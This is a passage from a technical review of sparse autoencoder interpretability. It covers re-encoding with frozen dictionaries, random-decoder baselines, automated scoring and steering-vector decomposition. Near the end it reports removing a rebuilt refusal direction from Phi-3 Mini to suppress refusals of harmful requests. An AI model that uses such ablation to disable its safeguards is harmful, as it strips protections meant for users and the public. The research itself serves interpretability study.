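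Smith took this worry seriously but thought it applied much less to re-encoding, because the dictionary still comes from an SAE. The solver can use only directions that were already useful to a simple encoder.

That reply covers the atoms better than the codes. In the example above, the solver gives the first atom a coefficient of zero, which correctly describes how to build the activation. But a later layer that reads along the first atom still receives 1.2, and it may respond as though the feature were weakly present. The projection is closer to what later layers receive, while the solver's code is closer to what earlier layers wrote, assuming the dictionary is right. An auditor trying to explain the model's behavior might reasonably look at both.

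O'Neill and colleagues reject the premise of the objection. They see no reason why a single linear map should be enough to read activations in the middle of a transformer, since these result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. Their proof that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code supports this view. Neither argument shows that any particular feature a solver finds affects the model's behavior, which only an intervention can test.

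### Interpretability scores for stronger encoders

O'Neill and colleagues measured whether more powerful encoding makes features harder to interpret. They compared the standard and perceptron SAEs for GPT-2 described earlier with a sparse-coding method that finds each code with 100 gradient steps, training all three on 406 million tokens of web text. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 features sampled from each, and a second instance used each explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the feature. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that were predicted.

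The median was about 0.6 for both the SAE and the iterative codes, and 0.83 for the perceptron. So the more elaborate methods did no worse than the SAE, and the perceptron did much better.

This is indirect evidence about re-encoding, because each system learned its own dictionary, and the perceptron's lead may come from better atoms, better codes or both. O'Neill and colleagues say the lead needs further investigation, and they attribute the iterative method's lower score to poor tuning. The iterative method reconstructed the activations worse than the SAE did (a normalised squared error of 0.070 against 0.061), which a well-run solver should not do, although it also used fewer atoms. The text came from the original training distribution rather than a new domain.

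The explanations were also based only on each feature's ten strongest activations, which O'Neill and colleagues list as a limitation. This matters more for re-encoding because Smith found that an encoder and a solver already agree on strong activations. A score based on the strongest examples could stay the same even if most of a feature's weaker activations changed.

### What random dictionaries score

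A high interpretability score after re-encoding would be more convincing if bad atoms scored badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they do on general web text, using the random decoders described earlier. They trained an encoder for a frozen random decoder, which is the same procedure as retraining one against an old dictionary, except that the atoms have no learned meaning. They also tested the looser variant, in which the atoms could move a limited distance.

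They scored the features in several ways. For probing, they picked the one or five features that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trained a classifier on them. Chance is 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced feature values on a word such as "Paris" with values from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still reports that people there speak French. These are the results for JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160:

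| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder, frozen | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Random decoder, limited movement | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) but does not specify which variant scored 0.87. The closest figure in the body is 0.88, for the variant with limited movement (in a BatchTopK SAE). For the variant with a fully frozen decoder, which is the one that resembles re-encoding, the paper plots the distribution of scores but gives no average. It would be a mistake to treat the explained variance of 0.58 and the interpretability score of 0.87 as results from the same SAE.

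The other headline figures also come from different variants. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the looser variant scored 0.73 on causal editing. The frozen decoder was clearly worse than the trained SAE on causal editing.

The looser variant is also not fully random, because training can give its atoms a large component along a real feature. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The score of 0.88 may partly reflect this training, so it is weaker evidence against learned atoms than the abstract implies.

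Even so, the results make automated scores less convincing as proof that re-encoding has worked. An automated score measures whether someone can predict when a feature fires from a short description. The encoder determines when features fire, and a trained encoder can apparently learn describable firing patterns even for atoms that mean little. When Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, freezing a random encoder and training the decoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This suggests that much of the interpretability comes from training the encoder, although a fair comparison would need the missing average for the frozen decoder.

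The probing results probably have a simpler explanation, which is that some of the 73,728 features will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The frozen decoder fell further behind when the classifier could use five features, which fits this explanation because features that correlate by chance are less likely to complement one another.

Causal editing is better at exposing bad atoms, but only in some settings. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, training failed completely for one random decoder, which explained none of the variance and had a probing score of exactly 0.5. Its causal-editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A useless dictionary can therefore score about 0.49 on that layer, which leaves the test little room to distinguish it from a good one.

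Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) ran a similar control on Earth embeddings in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a year of satellite observations of one 10-metre pixel of ground. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features, 16 of them active per pixel, on embeddings from Google's AlphaEarth model, and checked each feature against 20 groups of mapped concepts such as water and cropland. They counted a feature as aligned with a concept if it separated the concept's pixels from others with an AUROC of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

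Of the trained features, 88% were aligned with at most one group, compared with 89% with a frozen random decoder. This measure therefore doesn't show that the trained features represent single concepts. Both figures are high because the features are sparse. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of a concept's pixels and almost nowhere else, its AUROC is about $0.5 + p/2$, so it needs to fire on 30% of those pixels to reach 0.65. An average feature fires on only 1.6% of all pixels. Most features therefore align with no concept (80% of the trained ones), and these are included in the count of features aligned with at most one group.

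The trained and random dictionaries differed far more in reconstruction than on the main measure of interpretability, which is roughly what Korznikov and colleagues found in language models. The trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, and the random decoder left 22%. On embeddings from another model, Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. Two other measures of concept specificity slightly favoured the trained SAEs, though. The training and test pixels came from the same global sample, so there was no change of domain.

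Random controls also raise doubts about using a language model to judge interpretability. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on randomly initialised Pythia models often get interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models. A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the input words, and that may be enough for an SAE to find features that a language model can describe.

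### A procedure for checking labels

These results suggest checking re-encoded features on new-domain text that was not used to fit the encoder. The check should use a random sample of a few hundred features that fire on this text, since choosing the most interpretable ones would bias the result.

1. Run the old encoder and the new method on the same tokens and compare them feature by feature. If the old encoder fires on 1,000 tokens, the new method on 1,500, and both on 600, the new codes keep 60% of the old activations, and 60% of the new activations (900 of 1,500) are ones the old encoder did not produce. Correlate the strengths separately for strong and weak activations.

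2. Score the old label on the new activations. The protocol of Korznikov and colleagues works here: show a language model the label and 100 passages, 50 of which activate the feature at varying strengths, and count how often it guesses correctly which do. The other 50 passages should come from the new domain as well. If they come from general text, the vague label "medical text" will score well for almost any feature on medical records.

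3. Write new labels blind. Someone who has not seen the old label describes the feature from its new-domain passages, and a judge then tries to pick the old label out of ten candidates using only the new description. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Some of the nine wrong candidates should come from features with similar atoms, or the task is too easy.

4. Intervene on the model. On tokens where the new code uses the feature and the old one did not, subtract the atom times its coefficient from the activation and see whether the model's predictions change as the label implies. Do the same with a random direction of equal length.

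5. Repeat the scoring with a random dictionary of the same size, encoded the same way. For a retrained encoder, this means training another encoder against random atoms.

The label scores are easier to interpret with two reference points. Suppose the old labels are 85% accurate for the old encoder on general text, 75% for the old encoder on the new domain, and 70% for the new codes on that domain. The change of domain then accounts for ten points of the loss and the re-encoding for five. Without the 75% figure, a reader would attribute all fifteen points to re-encoding.

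With 100 passages, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points, so a small difference on a single feature could be noise, and only the average over many features is reliable. Balanced test sets also overstate how well labels predict activation in ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, and its label correctly identifies 90% of the passages that activate it and 90% of those that don't. The label scores 0.90 on a balanced test, but in ordinary text fewer than one in 100 of the passages that match it would activate the feature, because passages that don't activate it are so much more common. Anyone who plans to use the labels to predict where features fire should also estimate what fraction of matching passages in ordinary text activate the feature.

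The random control in step 5 requires choosing how to draw the atoms. Korznikov and colleagues reached an explained variance of 0.58 with atoms drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, and 0.46 with uniformly random directions. For a test on a new domain, the covariance should be computed from old-domain activations, because the frozen dictionary was not trained on the new domain.

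*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between trained dictionaries with a random baseline. In runs with little compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between atoms from different seeds was still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. A small SAE retrained for comparison could have the same problem, so a mismatch between its features and the old ones would be weak evidence about the old ones.

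### Equal error, different readouts

Many uses of activations depend on a linear readout, such as a probe that detects negation by computing $w \cdot x$ for some learned direction $w$. Replacing $x$ with its reconstruction changes the readout by $w \cdot (\hat{x} - x)$. The squared reconstruction error depends only on the length of $\hat{x} - x$, not its direction, so two codes with the same error can change the same readout by very different amounts.

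For example, suppose the activation is (5, 1) and a probe reads the second entry. One code reconstructs the activation as (5, 0) and another as (4, 1). Both have a squared error of 1, but only the second preserves the value the probe reads. A solver that minimises squared error will tend to drop small components first, whether or not the model or a probe depends on them.

In the random-decoder results, letting the random atoms move in BatchTopK SAEs improved reconstruction but made readouts less accurate. Explained variance rose from 0.57 to 0.79, while five-feature probing accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.72, though the classifiers used the codes rather than the reconstructions.

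To test re-encoding, researchers can train probes on the new domain's raw activations, for concepts that matter there, and apply them without refitting to the reconstructions from the old encoder, the new codes and a retrained SAE. Refitting would hide some of the distortion, because a new probe can learn to compensate for it. A second set of probes, trained on the codes themselves, tests whether a concept is easy to read from one or a few features, and a method can do well on one of these tests but badly on the other.

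### Decomposing steering vectors

People also use frozen dictionaries to work out what a steering vector contains. A steering vector is an extreme case of an unfamiliar input because it is often the difference between the activations on two prompts, which no text would produce as an activation. The decoder's bias $b$ appears in both activations and cancels, so a solver should decompose the vector without subtracting $b$. An ordinary encoder would subtract $b$ and then apply thresholds fitted to whole activations.

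The harder problem is negative coefficients. If one prompt contains a feature and the prompt being subtracted contains another, the second feature enters the difference with a minus sign. Take the atoms from the solver examples, $a_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the vector

$$v = a_1 - a_2 = (0.4, -0.8, 0).$$

The best non-negative code leaves out $a_2$ and gives $a_1$ a coefficient of 0.4, less than half its true value of 1. The squared error is 80% of the squared length of $v$. A solver that allows negative coefficients recovers the code (1, −1) exactly.

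An experiment by Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda at DeepMind suggests that the negative part can matter in practice. They used an SAE's own encoder to interpret the difference between GPT-2 XL's activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Many features on the first prompt were easy to interpret, including two for weddings, but a vector built only from interpretable features picked by hand steered much worse than the original difference vector. A vector built from the ten strongest features at each position of the first prompt improved drastically when they also subtracted the three or five strongest features active only on the second. The subtracted features seemed to relate to the word "constantly", and Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them helped.

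One remedy is to encode the two prompts separately and subtract the codes. Each input is then an ordinary activation, the coefficients stay non-negative until the subtraction, and a negative difference means that the feature was weaker on the first prompt. Allowing negative coefficients in the solver also works, but a negative coefficient could then mean either that the subtracted prompt contained the feature or only that subtracting the atom improved the fit.

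Gradient pursuit has had mixed success on steering vectors. In the Phi-3 Mini experiment, it reduced a direction that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests to two atoms, both of which fired on refusal-like text. FISTA gave the same two atoms, as did taking the difference between the average codes for harmless and harmful prompts. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model suppressed refusals better than removing the original one, without lowering the model's MMLU score. However, the test used only 100 prompts, and results got worse with a few more or fewer atoms. The direction was also extracted from the weights of a modified model by a method that leaves its sign undetermined, so anyone repeating the experiment with a non-negative solver should try both signs.

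A vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was harder to decompose. A combination of three atoms steered Phi-3 Mini less effectively than the original vector, though the text stayed more coherent at high steering strengths. On two generations of Google's Gemma models, the experimenters found no sparse combination of atoms that reproduced the steering effect.
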